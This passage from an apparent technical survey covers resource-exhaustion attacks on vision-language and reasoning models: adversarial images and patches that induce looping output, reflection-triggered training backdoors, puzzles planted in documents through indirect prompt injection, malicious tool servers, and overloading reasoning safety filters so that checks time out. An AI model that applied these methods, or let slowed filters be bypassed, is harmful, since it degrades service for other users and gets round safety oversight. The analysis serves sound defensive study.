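
amplification factor for tokens ≤ output cap ÷ average ordinary answer.

If ordinary answers average 100 tokens and output is capped at 1,000, no attack can make an answer more than 10 times longer than average. Raising the cap to 10,000 raises that limit to 100 times, even though the model and its ordinary answers have not changed.

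Gao and colleagues' tests with different caps show how much this matters. BLIP-2's ordinary captions stayed at about 8 or 9 tokens throughout.

| Output cap | Average answer under attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 62 tokens | 7.8 |
| 256 | 109 tokens | 13 |
| 512 | 227 tokens | 26 |
| 1,024 | 418 tokens | 51 |

The attack produced answers that filled between 41 and 48 per cent of the maximum length each time. The factor rose more than sixfold because the testers allowed longer answers, not because the method improved.

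The limit applies strictly only to tokens. Every request takes some fixed amount of energy and time to read the picture, so energy and time usually rise by a smaller factor than tokens do. BLIP-2's tokens, for example, rose 25.7-fold and its energy use 20-fold. But later tokens can take more energy and time than earlier ones because the KV cache grows, and BLIP's energy use rose 43-fold while its tokens rose 32-fold.

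### Trapping the model in a loop

Verbose Images made answers more varied. Later attacks did the opposite, because a model that has started repeating itself may never come to an end. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LingoLoop Attack*, began by examining where answers normally stop. They had models caption 10,000 pictures and recorded the probability of the end-of-sequence token after each kind of word. It was much higher after punctuation than after adjectives or adverbs. Their first loss therefore gives each position a weight wᵢ, which is larger where an ending is more likely:

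L = (1 ÷ N) × Σ wᵢ × pᵢ(end).

They also found that the hidden states in looping answers were smaller and varied less in size. Their second loss is the average size of the hidden states over all layers and output tokens. Lowering it confines the model to a narrow range of hidden states, and the text becomes repetitive.

The team tested four models with white-box access, 200 images from each of the same two collections and a cap of 1,024 tokens. These are the MS-COCO results:

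| Model | Ordinary answer | Verbose Images | LingoLoop | Energy, ordinary → LingoLoop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 86 tokens | 332 tokens | 1,002 tokens | 429 → 3,152 J |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 67 tokens | 395 tokens | 1,020 tokens | 430 → 7,091 J |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89 tokens | 346 tokens | 798 tokens | 445 → 3,840 J |
| InternVL3-8B | 76 tokens | 362 tokens | 554 tokens | 379 → 2,772 J |

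LingoLoop was clearly stronger than Verbose Images, but its analysis of word types explains only a small part of the gain. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Verbose Images reached 328 tokens. Lowering the end-of-sequence probability equally at every position reached 844, and weighting the positions by word type raised this to 927. The loss on hidden states reached 562 by itself. The complete attack reached the 1,024-token cap, which may hide how much better it is than the partial versions.

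Fu and colleagues' headline factor of 367 comes from another test, in which they made pictures under a cap of 2,048 tokens and then raised the cap to 32K. Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote an average of 23,055 tokens for the altered ImageNet pictures, compared with 63 for unaltered ones. At the ordinary cap of 1,024, the factor for the same model was about 16. The test shows that a loop can last far longer than the answers used to create it, but not every loop does. With MS-COCO pictures, the average answer filled 88 per cent of the 8K cap but 73 per cent of the 32K cap.

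The effect of an altered picture also depends on the question sent with it. The team altered pictures for one question, with output capped at 2,048 tokens, and then tested them with others. Rewordings of the same request still produced 550 to 611 tokens, about a quarter to a third of the full effect. Unrelated general-knowledge questions produced 129 to 209, compared with 10 to 52 for unaltered pictures. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing. An attacker who sends requests directly can choose the question, but one who plants a picture for other people to use can't, and should expect a weaker effect.

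Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Consumption Red-Teaming for Large Vision-Language Models*, a different team from the one behind Verbose Images, specify the loop directly. Later papers cite their attack as RECALLED, but the team now calls it RECITE. They take the first phrase of the model's ordinary answer and build a target text that repeats either its last word or the whole phrase. Then they alter the picture until the model is likely to write that target. The loss is the standard one for training language models:

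L = −Σ log P(target token i | picture, question, earlier target tokens).

After a few repetitions, the loop sustains itself because each repetition makes the next more probable and widens the gap between the most likely token and the second most likely. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random, then has little effect. Many systems can also apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens already used. The team saw the model keep repeating itself under this penalty by switching from "flowers" to close variants such as "flower". In Fu and colleagues' tests, LingoLoop also pushed the output to the 1,024-token cap at every penalty they tried.

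RECITE needs the model's weights to calculate how to alter an image. The team tested it on seven models from the Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP families, using 50 ImageNet pictures and answers capped at 2,048 tokens. Ordinary answers averaged 34 to 197 tokens, depending on the model. Attacks using a repeated word raised the averages to between 2,021 and 2,048.

These averages appear to exclude failed attacks. With a repeated phrase, the attack on the smaller LLaVA model succeeded for only 38 per cent of pictures, yet the average answer was exactly 2,048 tokens, which is possible only if every answer counted reached that cap. The omission matters less for repeated words, because success rates ranged from 78 to 100 per cent.

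The figures for response time also need careful interpretation. Gao, Zhang and colleagues report a 26-fold increase in their abstract and a 54-fold increase in their results. They measured three models, whose response times rose by factors of 6, 31 and 55. The factor of 6 comes from a version of InstructBLIP that took 191 seconds to answer an ordinary request, so that test is weak evidence about a service with suitable hardware.

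Altering a picture with RECITE took between 15 and 61 seconds, while a comparable attack through text took between 29 minutes and 1 hour 45 minutes. Pixel values can change smoothly, so the attacker can calculate which way to adjust them, whereas the text attack has to try one word replacement after another.

### Finding a long-winded prompt first

All these methods calculate the alterations from the probabilities of individual tokens. None of them optimises the length of the answer directly, because length is a whole number and doesn't show whether to raise or lower a pixel's value. *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by splitting its verbose-text induction attack into two steps.

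In the first step, they train a small language model to write prompts for the VLM's language model. The training method is reinforcement learning, and the reward is the length of the reply. In the second, they alter a picture so that its visual tokens resemble the vectors of the best prompt. If vᵢ is a visual token and tᵢ the matching vector from the prompt, the loss is

L = −mean of cos(vᵢ, tᵢ) + α × standard deviation of cos(vᵢ, tᵢ).

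The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The second term, weighted by α, stops the optimisation from matching some visual tokens very well and others poorly.

The second step doesn't require running the large language model, so it takes less computation. Luo and colleagues describe the attacker's access as "gray-box", meaning the attacker knows the weights of the vision encoder and projector but not those of the language model. In practice, the attacker also needs the language model's table of word vectors, since the tᵢ come from it. Many VLMs reuse a published vision encoder, but the attacker still couldn't use this method against a provider that keeps its projector and word vectors secret.

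The team tested 100 MS-COCO pictures on four models, with output capped at 1,024 tokens. Three of the models reached the cap on every picture, and InstructBLIP averaged 1,014 tokens. The attack multiplied the usual output length by 121.9 for BLIP-2, 87.2 for InstructBLIP, 9.4 for LLaVA-1.5 and 6.5 for Qwen2-VL. BLIP-2 and Qwen2-VL both wrote 1,024 tokens under attack, and their factors differ because their ordinary answers averaged 8 and 158 tokens, so the factors don't show that BLIP-2 is nearly twenty times as vulnerable.

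### One patch for many videos

Gao, Gu and colleagues extended their Verbose Images attack to video in *Energy-Latency Manipulation of Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Verbose Samples* (2024). Video models are harder to attack this way because they use only some of the frames and combine information across them, which can weaken the effect of small changes. Live video also leaves no time to optimise the changes to each frame.

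In *VIDDoS*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) instead use a small square patch that replaces part of every video frame, usually in a corner. They optimise it once on a set of videos and can then add it to others without further calculation. The loss steers the model towards a long, repetitive text. It also penalises the end-of-sequence token and, at the first position, the words "Yes" and "No", because most test questions called for one of these answers.

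The VidDoS paper tested its attack on LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and Video-LLaVA-7B, with white-box access and a cap of 512 tokens. On driving videos from the BDDX collection, the attack lengthened Qwen3-VL's answers from 2 to 395 tokens and Video-LLaVA's from 2 to 411. Verbose Images, adapted by altering the sampled frames, left both models' answers at about 2 tokens. A version of VidDoS that added faint noise instead of replacing pixels also failed, so the attack needed its visible patch, which makes it easier to notice than an altered photograph.

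Tang and colleagues say that response time rose more than 15-fold, but their measurements for Qwen3-VL on BDDX show a rise from 0.16 to 15.57 seconds, a factor of about 97. The figure of 15 matches the number of extra seconds. The size of the effect is uncertain because the model's output on BDDX averaged 395, 173 and 487 tokens in three experiments. A patch made for one set of driving videos worked almost as well on another, with 487 tokens, but produced only 63 on general videos.

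The team also simulated a car that asks the model whether the driver should take over. The system handles one question at a time, so delays build up. If tₙ is the time needed for question n and questions arrive every Δ seconds, the total delay is

dₙ = tₙ + max(0, dₙ₋₁ − Δ).

If each answer takes 15.6 seconds and a new question comes every second, the first answer would arrive 15.6 seconds after its question, the second 30.2 seconds after and the third 44.8 seconds after. Drivers need about 2.7 seconds to regain control, so even the first answer would come too late. However, the simulated system let the model write hundreds of tokens in reply to a yes-or-no question. With a cap of 8 tokens, the same attack could make a 2-token answer at most four times as long.

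### How close the attacks come to the limit

The table sets some of these results against the highest factor that the cap allowed. The RECITE figures are for repeated words.

| Attack | Model | Output cap | Ordinary answer | Highest possible factor | Measured factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose Images | InstructBLIP | 512 | 64 | 8.0 | 2.2 |
| Verbose Images | BLIP | 512 | 10 | 51 | 32 |
| LingoLoop | InternVL3-8B | 1,024 | 76 | 13 | 7.3 |
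| LingoLoop | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1,024 | 67 | 15.4 | 15.3 |
| RECITE | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2,048 | 197 | 10.4 | 10.3 |
| RECITE | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2,048 | 34 | 60 | 59 |
| Verbose-text induction | Qwen2-VL-2B | 1,024 | 158 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Verbose-text induction | BLIP-2 | 1,024 | 8 | 122 | 122 |
| VidDoS | Video-LLaVA-7B | 512 | 2 | 256 | 206 |

Once an attack fills the cap, its factor is the cap divided by the normal answer length, so it can't show which of two successful attacks is stronger. A large factor also doesn't mean a large load. VidDoS has the highest factor in the table, but the answers it caused averaged 411 tokens, while RECITE, with a factor of 10, made Qwen2.5-VL-32B write about 2,020.

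The effect of Verbose Images on InstructBLIP varied widely with the test conditions. The attack produced 140 tokens in the original experiments, 332 in Fu and colleagues' and 1,004 in Luo and colleagues', or 2.2, 3.9 and 86 times the normal length. Both later teams doubled the cap on output length and always took the most likely token instead of choosing at random. Luo and colleagues also asked a question that normally brought a 12-token answer, and they optimised each picture for more than sixteen times as many rounds as Fu and colleagues. A provider should therefore test an attack with its own caps and typical questions before relying on a published factor.

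Commercial services often allow much longer answers than these experiments did. Gao, Zhang and colleagues list an output limit of 128,000 tokens for GPT-5, a 2025 model. With that limit, an attack could make an ordinary answer of 100 tokens at most 1,280 times as long, and a reasoning answer of about 7,000 tokens at most 18 times as long. However, a model may well stop long before its limit.

### Long answers planted in training

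An attacker who can tamper with a model's training data can plant a backdoor instead of calculating alterations for each picture. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Gu and colleagues treat this as another way of delivering the same attack, since the added computation still comes from extra output tokens. They note that flipping single bits in a model's stored weights can also change when it ends an answer.

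Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, used faint reflections, such as the shape of a bicycle or a bus on a windscreen, as the trigger. They added reflections to 10 per cent of the training images in DriveLM, a collection of driving scenes with questions and answers. They placed a long irrelevant text, either a funny story or a software update notice, before the correct answers for those images. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B and LLaMA-Adapter, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the altered collection.

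The trigger was unreliable. Across 24 combinations of model, reflection and added text, it produced the irrelevant text in 0 to 46 per cent of cases, averaging about 23 per cent. Liu and colleagues give answer lengths for one example, in which LLaMA-Adapter's average answer grew from 177 to 229 words, a factor of 1.3. The trigger worked in 28 per cent of those cases. If the other answers kept their usual length, each successful trigger added about 186 words, roughly doubling the answer.

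This backdoor adds a text of limited length before the model's normal answer, so it doesn't push the output towards the cap as a loop does. Even a short delay can matter in a car, however. The attacker needs no access to the model once it is in use, but must control a tenth of the training data, which is hard. The experiments don't show how well the attack would work with a much smaller share of a large, mixed collection.

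## Attacks without access to the model, and attacks on reasoning and tool use

Most of the attacks described so far require access to the model's weights or control over its training data, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give outsiders neither for their main commercial models. An attacker who can only send requests has to use the model's replies to work out what slows it down. In the best test so far, images altered using such replies roughly doubled the response times of three commercial models. Ordinary text can increase computation more, because a model that reasons before it answers may generate thousands of tokens on a puzzle, and a model that uses tools may generate that many at every call.

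### What the interface reveals

An attacker without access to the model's weights benefits most from a service that returns the probability of each possible next token. With these probabilities, the attacker can see whether a change to the picture has made the answer less likely to end, even if its length hasn't changed. If the service returns only text, the attacker learns nothing until the length of the finished answer changes. The full text is hardly more useful than a token count, since the wording matters little for this purpose.

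Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) assume in *VLMInferSlow* that OpenAI, Google and other large providers return token probabilities, but they tested their attack only on open models. The attack uses the probability of the end-of-sequence token at every position, along with the 100 most likely tokens, so a service that returned only a few candidates would weaken it. Finished answers and token counts are easier to get. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained both from GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *ChronoPatch*. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) note in *OverThink* that OpenAI and Anthropic hide the reasoning text from users, but the team could still count the reasoning tokens.

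### Altering pictures by trial and error

VLMInferSlow searches for faint changes to a picture that lengthen the model's answer or delay its end. With the paper's settings, this takes about 5,000 queries per picture. The table compares its results on 1,000 MS-COCO photographs with those from two uses of the white-box attack Verbose Images. In the first, the attacker had the target model's weights. In the second, the attacker made the pictures using other models and then tried them on the target.

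| Model | VLMInferSlow: answer length | VLMInferSlow: response time | Verbose Images with the weights: length | Verbose Images made on other models: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | +128% | +106% | +122% | −3% |
| BLIP | +72% | +55% | +125% | −7% |
| GIT | +76% | +67% | +100% | +8% |
| Florence | +52% | +42% | +20% | −3% |

The largest rise in response time, 115 per cent, came from GIT with ImageNet pictures. All four models are small, and the version of Flamingo tested has a language model of only 125 million parameters. On the larger LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and MiniGPT-4, the attack lengthened answers by 79, 61 and 47 per cent.

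Wang and colleagues conclude that their attack is about as effective as white-box methods, but they gave those methods 50 rounds of optimisation and their own 500. Verbose Images, one of the white-box methods, made BLIP's answers 32 times as long in its original tests but little more than doubled them in this comparison. Access to the weights therefore probably helps an attacker much more than it appears to from the table.

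Altered pictures transfer poorly between models, as the last column shows. Simply saving the photographs as compressed JPEG files lengthened BLIP's answers by 29 per cent, more than any of the transferred pictures did on MS-COCO. The attack's changes exploit details of one network, and another network doesn't respond to them in the same way. An attacker therefore can't prepare a picture of this kind on an open model and expect it to slow down a closed one.

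When Wang and colleagues used only the length of the answer as a guide, they still lengthened Flamingo's answers by 64 per cent, half the full effect. ChronoPatch uses nothing but length. It changes small patches that cover at most 5 per cent of the picture. These are the results for 1,000 photographs from Flickr30K, with output capped at 512 tokens for BLIP and 1,024 for the others:

| Model | Ordinary answer | Altered picture | Response time |
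|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Large | 23 tokens | 32 tokens | +44% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 126 tokens | 183 tokens | +46% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 407 tokens | 921 tokens | +139% |
| InternVL3-8B | 243 tokens | 1,015 tokens | +291% |

InternVL3's answers nearly reached the cap, so no attack could have made them much longer. Much of the extra text was repetition. On MS-COCO, the share of repeated four-word sequences in the answers rose from 8 to 66 per cent.

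ChronoPatch also slowed responses more than Verbose Images did in seven of eight comparisons, but Xing and colleagues confined Verbose Images, which normally alters every pixel, to an equally small part of the picture. Under this restriction, Verbose Images lengthened BLIP's answers by only 4 per cent on MS-COCO.

On Qwen3-VL-8B, the search found a patch that made the model write up to its output limit for 96 per cent of pictures, after an average of 961 queries. Random search succeeded for 63 per cent, so an attacker doesn't need a sophisticated method. Other models were harder to attack. After 20,000 queries on LLaVA or 40,000 on BLIP, the attack was still 8 or 9 per cent short of its final effect, and making a patch less visible took thousands more queries.

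The attack also needed more queries on larger models. Within 500 queries, it made answers reach the cap for 92 per cent of pictures on the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, but only 36 per cent on the 32-billion version. With enough queries, it still more than doubled the length of the larger model's answers.

Xing and colleagues then tried three commercial services, with at most 500 queries each.

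| Service | Answer length | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +82% | 2.25 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | +42% | 1.82 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +38% | 2.29 times |

This is good evidence that an ordinary customer can make a closed model do extra computation by sending it an altered picture. But the effect is modest, and all three companies have since released newer models. Response time rose more than answer length on every service, whereas on the open models the two rose almost together. Because the team measured response time at the customer's end, it includes delays from the network and the provider's queues, so answer length is a more reliable measure of the extra computation.

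The search also uses the service. If finding one picture takes all 500 queries, the attacker has to send the finished picture to GPT-5 more than 600 times before the extra output exceeds the output generated during the search. For Claude, the figure is about 1,300.

### Reasoning that the user never sees

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

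cost ≈ κ × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens),

where κ is the average cost of a token. This is a simplification, since input tokens usually take less time than output tokens, but it shows where the new risk lies. The model decides how long to reason according to how demanding the input seems. The middle term can therefore grow by thousands of tokens while the answer remains one correct sentence.

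OverThink exploits this by hiding a puzzle in a web page or file that an application later gives to a model along with a user's question. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which instructions reach a model through content it reads on a user's behalf. In one example, a user asks when the first human landed on Mars. The model correctly answers that nobody has, but working through the hidden puzzle first increases its reasoning from 384 to 10,624 tokens.

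The paper first appeared in February 2025, and Kumar and colleagues have since added newer models. Their largest experiment tested nine models using only text. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens for four of them on two question-answering datasets, with 100 questions from each.

| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 160 → 7,440 (46×) |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 150 → 2,940 (20×) |
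| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 160 → 6,120 (39×) |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 140 → 2,870 (20×) |

The headline factor of 46 comes from o1 on SQuAD, where ordinary questions need very little reasoning. The attack added about as many tokens on FreshQA, but the factor was only 13. Accuracy changed little. On FreshQA, for example, it fell from 84 to 80 per cent for GPT-5 and rose from 78 to 83 per cent for Claude 3.7. When the team fitted the puzzle to the surrounding document and refined it, GPT-5's reasoning on FreshQA reached 15,500 tokens, nearly 28 times the usual amount.

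Newer models have not become more resistant. On ordinary FreshQA questions, o3-mini and the later GPT-5 both used about 560 reasoning tokens. Under attack, o3-mini used 2,180 and GPT-5 used about 3,600. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

Unlike altered pixels, these puzzles transfer well between models. Puzzles refined on o1 made DeepSeek-R1 reason 12 times as long, slightly more than puzzles refined on DeepSeek-R1 itself (10.5 times). Puzzles refined on DeepSeek-R1 made o1 reason 11.4 times as long. Transfer was weakest from o1-mini to o1, at 2.9 times. The puzzles probably transfer because different models learn to read the same language and check their work in similar ways. A problem's difficulty for people is a poor predictor of how long models reason about it. Three models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku but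 only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

In ReasoningBomb, the attacker sends a short puzzle as the request itself, rather than hiding anything in a document. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write these puzzles. The training used internal signals from an open model, but the finished puzzles also worked on commercial models. All the tests used text. The table gives the average combined length of reasoning and answer for three kinds of ordinary question and for attack prompts of up to 256 tokens.

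| Model | Short factual questions | Trick questions | Competition mathematics | ReasoningBomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 195 | 1,266 | 3,738 | 4,148 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 6,407 | 18,136 | 21,538 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 1,505 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 4,253 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 2,411 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| Average of all ten models | 1,158 | 4,267 | 11,926 | 18,759 |

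DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3. The attack multiplied the length of a short factual answer by similar factors, 27 for DeepSeek-R1 and 21 for DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek-R1 generated five times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3.

The paper's best-known figure, 286.7, is the ratio of output tokens to prompt tokens for the shortest attack prompts, which averaged 60 tokens and produced 17,096. The ratio matters to a provider that limits or charges for input, but it isn't an amplification factor in the usual sense, because it doesn't compare the attack with an ordinary request. The same ratio for the competition problems is 97. The attack prompts produced 6 to 7 times as many tokens as ordinary questions, but that figure is an average over two very different collections. The 256-token prompts produced 16 times as many tokens as the short factual questions and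 4.4 times as many as the trick questions. They produced only 1.6 times as many as the competition mathematics problems, so a legitimate user who submits similar problems may cost the provider more than half as much as an attacker does.

A puzzle that makes a model reason for longer when sent by itself may not do so inside someone else's document. When Kumar and colleagues tested ReasoningBomb on o1 as a baseline for their own attack, OverThink, it increased reasoning by only 12 per cent, while OverThink increased it nearly fifteenfold.

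### Pictures that make a model reason longer

Kumar and colleagues also tested 15 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair showed an ordinary object, such as an apple, and the other added distracting material, such as an unusual art style, a chart or text in a less common language. The user asked a simple question about the object. With the distracting material, GPT-5's reasoning grew from 900 to 2,000 tokens (2.2 times), Claude Sonnet 5's from 1,200 to 1,800 (1.5 times) and Kimi K2.6's from 1,400 to 3,800 (2.7 times). Output tokens, which the paper counts separately, rose less, by factors of 1.25 to 1.8. With so few pictures, the exact factors are uncertain, but they are far below those for text. An attacker can make such a picture without querying the target, but anyone who looks at it can see the additions.

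Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, showed readable signs to robot models. They used Gemma 3 to search for wordings that cause long answers, then inserted the best four into 3,000 road photographs that they had not used in the search. The models were instructed to reply with a one-sentence driving decision. They also printed a sign on A3 paper and placed it in an office, about two metres from a small robotic vehicle's camera.

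| Model | Response time, four texts in road photographs | Response time, printed sign |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 1.15 to 2.24 times | 4.74 times |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.81 to 3.11 times | 2.06 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.25 to 6.96 times | 2.03 times |

The search did not use Kimi-VL or Qwen3-VL, so the signs transfer between models. The content of the text also matters, since signs with arbitrary text changed response times by at most 4 per cent, while a plain invitation to reason step by step raised them by about a third on Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL.

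The size of the effect is much less certain. On a subset of 100 photographs, one sign raised Gemma 3's average response time 16.75-fold, while the strongest result Han and colleagues report for the full set is 6.96-fold. The office test used a single static scene and three repetitions. It showed that a camera can capture the text well enough for the attack to work, but didn't test how a moving vehicle would respond to a sign that is blurred, distant or visible for only a second or two.

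The signs require much less access than faint pixel changes do. The attacker doesn't need to know the robot's instructions, send it a file or see its answers. However, people nearby can see the signs, as they can the patches in VidDoS.

### Costs that multiply across tool calls

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a calendar and reading what they return. Each step is a separate generation with its own output cap, so the limit for the whole task is

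total output ≤ number of generations × output cap.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack through a malicious tool server. The server uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It leads the agent to call the same tool repeatedly, writing a very long request each time, before it returns the correct result. The user still gets a good answer, and each generation stays within its length limit.

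The team tested six open-weight models in a simulator, using text only and an output cap of 16,384 tokens per generation. These are the highest and lowest factors, with a third case between them:

| Model and test collection | Ordinary output | Output under attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 tokens | 57,255 tokens | 658 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ToolBench | 260 tokens | 81,830 tokens | 315 |
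| Seed 32B, ToolBench | 1,298 tokens | 85,037 tokens | 66 |

The model with the factor of 658 wrote the fewest tokens of the three. Output under attack was between 57,000 and 91,000 tokens in all twelve combinations of model and collection. Six calls at the cap would produce about 98,000 tokens, so the attack used most of the limit in every combination. The factors therefore depend mainly on the length of the ordinary output. Llama's energy use on ToolBench rose 561-fold, more than its output, as expected when later tokens have to attend to a long history.

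The history of earlier calls also adds to the input. If each of six calls adds 10,000 tokens, the server has to reprocess a total of 150,000 earlier tokens by the sixth call, unless it keeps the cache between calls.

Depending on the model, 76 to 96 per cent of the attacked tasks ran long and ended in a correct answer. Without an attack, the models completed 84 to 100 per cent of tasks. The attacker must first get the agent to use the malicious server. Zhou and colleagues tested only tasks that needed a single tool, and they used prepared results instead of live ones, so a commercial agent might behave differently.

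Kumar and colleagues tested real coding agents by planting puzzles in the instructions and code that the agents read. The largest effects came from skill files, which are reusable instructions for a type of task. Codex, running GPT-5.4, wrote 9,929 output tokens instead of 2,657 because it created extra files to solve the puzzle. OpenCode, running Kimi K2.6, used 9,175 reasoning tokens instead of 722. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, used 622 reasoning tokens instead of 225, and was hardly affected when the puzzle was in ordinary code. All the finished programs passed their tests.

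These experiments didn't involve images either. With an agent that works from screenshots, every needless step would also add another picture to the history.

### Safety filters that reason

Many agents send each planned action, or the material they have just read, to a second model that checks it for danger. If this filter reasons about what it checks, an attacker can overload the filter instead of the agent. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes an attack that plants structured content in data an agent fetches. The content imitates the format of the filter's analysis and causes the filter to reason in long loops. The attacker needs no access to the agent, the weights or the system's instructions.

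Filters tested alone used 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual. In complete web, desktop, coding and multi-agent systems, latency rose by up to 148 times. Content refined on one open model worked on eight different filter models, which again suggests that attacks made of meaningful text transfer well. These results concern content that the filter reads, not altered pixels. Han and colleagues' signs suggest that a filter that checks screenshots could read such content in an image, but this is an extrapolation.

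A filter often serves many agents at once, and Gu and colleagues list filters among the shared resources where extra load affects other users. In the experiments in *From Shield to Target*, a single poisoned document could starve other agents that relied on the same filter. The operator must then decide what happens when a check times out. If the system blocks the action, the attacker has stopped the agent from working, but if it allows the action, the attacker has bypassed the safety check by slowing it down.

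## When costly requests slow the service for other users

Most of the experiments on altered pictures and puzzles measured only the manipulated request. An attacker's answer can take a minute instead of five seconds without making anyone else worse off. Other users lose service only if the extra work leaves too little of something their requests also need, such as GPU time or cache memory.

Even for the manipulated request, a large amplification factor may cause only a small delay. In their survey, Gu and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If an attack makes one stage A times as long, and that stage normally takes a fraction f of the response time, the whole response takes

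1 + f × (A − 1)

times as long. Suppose image encoding normally takes 5 per cent of the response time. An attack that makes encoding ten times as long then lengthens the response by 45 per cent. If decoding takes 95 per cent of the time, the same factor makes the response 9.55 times as long. For a user who gives up after four times the usual wait, an attack on the encoder would need a factor above 61, while an attack on decoding would need one of only about 4.2.

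The formula assumes that the stages run one after another and that nothing else changes. It describes a single request, so it can't be used to predict the effect on other users, which depends on how busy the server already is.

### How extra work turns into waiting

A server's load is the work that arrives in a given time divided by the work it can do in that time. If a share s of the requests each takes A times the usual work, and the number of requests stays the same, then

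new load = old load × (1 + s × (A − 1)).

When 8 per cent of requests take ten times the usual work, total work rises by a factor of 0.92 + 0.08 × 10 = 1.72. A service running at 60 per cent load would then reach 103 per cent, so more work would arrive than it could complete. The table shows the share of hostile requests that would bring a service to exactly 100 per cent load.

| Load before the attack | Hostile requests take 2 times the work | 10 times | 50 times |
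|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | impossible | 26% | 4.8% |
| 60% | 67% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 11% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

The altered pictures that Xing and colleagues sent to commercial services lengthened answers by 38 to 82 per cent. Such pictures could overload a service only if it was already very busy or received a great many of them. Puzzles that make a model's reasoning ten times as long are a threat at much lower loads.

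When load passes 100 per cent, the queue grows gradually rather than causing an immediate outage. At 103 per cent, about two seconds' more work arrives each minute than the server can do. After an hour, the queue holds nearly two minutes of work. If the attack then stops, the server needs about five minutes to clear it. Waits also grow well before load reaches 100 per cent. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and one request served at a time, the average wait is load ÷ (1 − load) times the average processing time. This is 1.5 processing times at 60 per cent load, 9 at 90 per cent and 19 at 95 per cent.

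A language-model server handles many requests at once, so the example applies only loosely. A long answer takes up one place in the batch and some memory, but other requests can continue.

### Long answers when memory is free

In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang and colleagues tested how much long answers harm other users. They ran Qwen3-8B on vLLM with one 48 GB GPU and up to 16 requests in a batch. The hostile requests came from LoopLLM, a text attack that traps a model in repetition, much as LingoLoop does with pictures. When 50 to 75 per cent of requests were hostile, other users' time to first token rose by only about 3 to 5.7 per cent.

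Continuous batching explains most of this. A hostile request holds one of the sixteen places for a long time, but requests in the other places finish and make room for new ones. By Wang and colleagues' calculation, a hostile request adds at most

its own prefill time ÷ batch size

to the average wait of another user. With a prefill of 100 milliseconds and a batch of 16, that is about 6 milliseconds. The length of the hostile answer doesn't appear in the formula.

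The calculation holds only if the server has free memory and is less than about 94 per cent busy. Hostile requests run much longer than ordinary ones, so a steady stream of them would eventually fill all sixteen places and make new requests wait. The effect therefore stays small only if the attacker cannot keep many requests running at once.

Users also received their answers slightly more slowly. The time per output token rose by 5 milliseconds, or about 7 per cent, because the GPU reads the cache of every active request at each decoding step. On this GPU, filling an empty cache would increase the data read per step from 16 GB (the weights alone) to 43 GB. Each step would then take at most about 2.7 times as long, which would be unpleasant for users but would not cause an outage.

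### When the cache is full

A nearly full cache can delay other users through head-of-line blocking, in which a request that cannot start holds up those behind it. By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival. If the first request in the queue doesn't fit into the free memory, vLLM admits none of the requests behind it, even smaller ones that would fit. For example, suppose the cache has room for 1,500 more tokens and the next request contains a picture of 2,000 visual tokens. A 100-token text question behind it has to wait until another answer finishes, although the GPU could process the question at once.

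Running requests also need more memory as their answers grow. When memory runs out, vLLM evicts the request it admitted most recently. Current versions discard that request's cache and put the request at the front of the queue. Once there is room again, the server must reprocess the prompt and all the text written so far before it can continue the answer. Some older versions instead copied the cache to the computer's main memory, which avoided the reprocessing but added transfer time.

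For a request with 2,000 visual tokens and 2,000 output tokens, recomputation takes about 74 trillion operations by the earlier formulas for Qwen3 8B. The eight-chip machine in the earlier example can do this in only about 0.05 seconds, about as long as 18 decoding steps for a single request. The user may wait much longer, because the request can't resume until enough memory is free. If the server is still short of memory, it may soon evict the request again.

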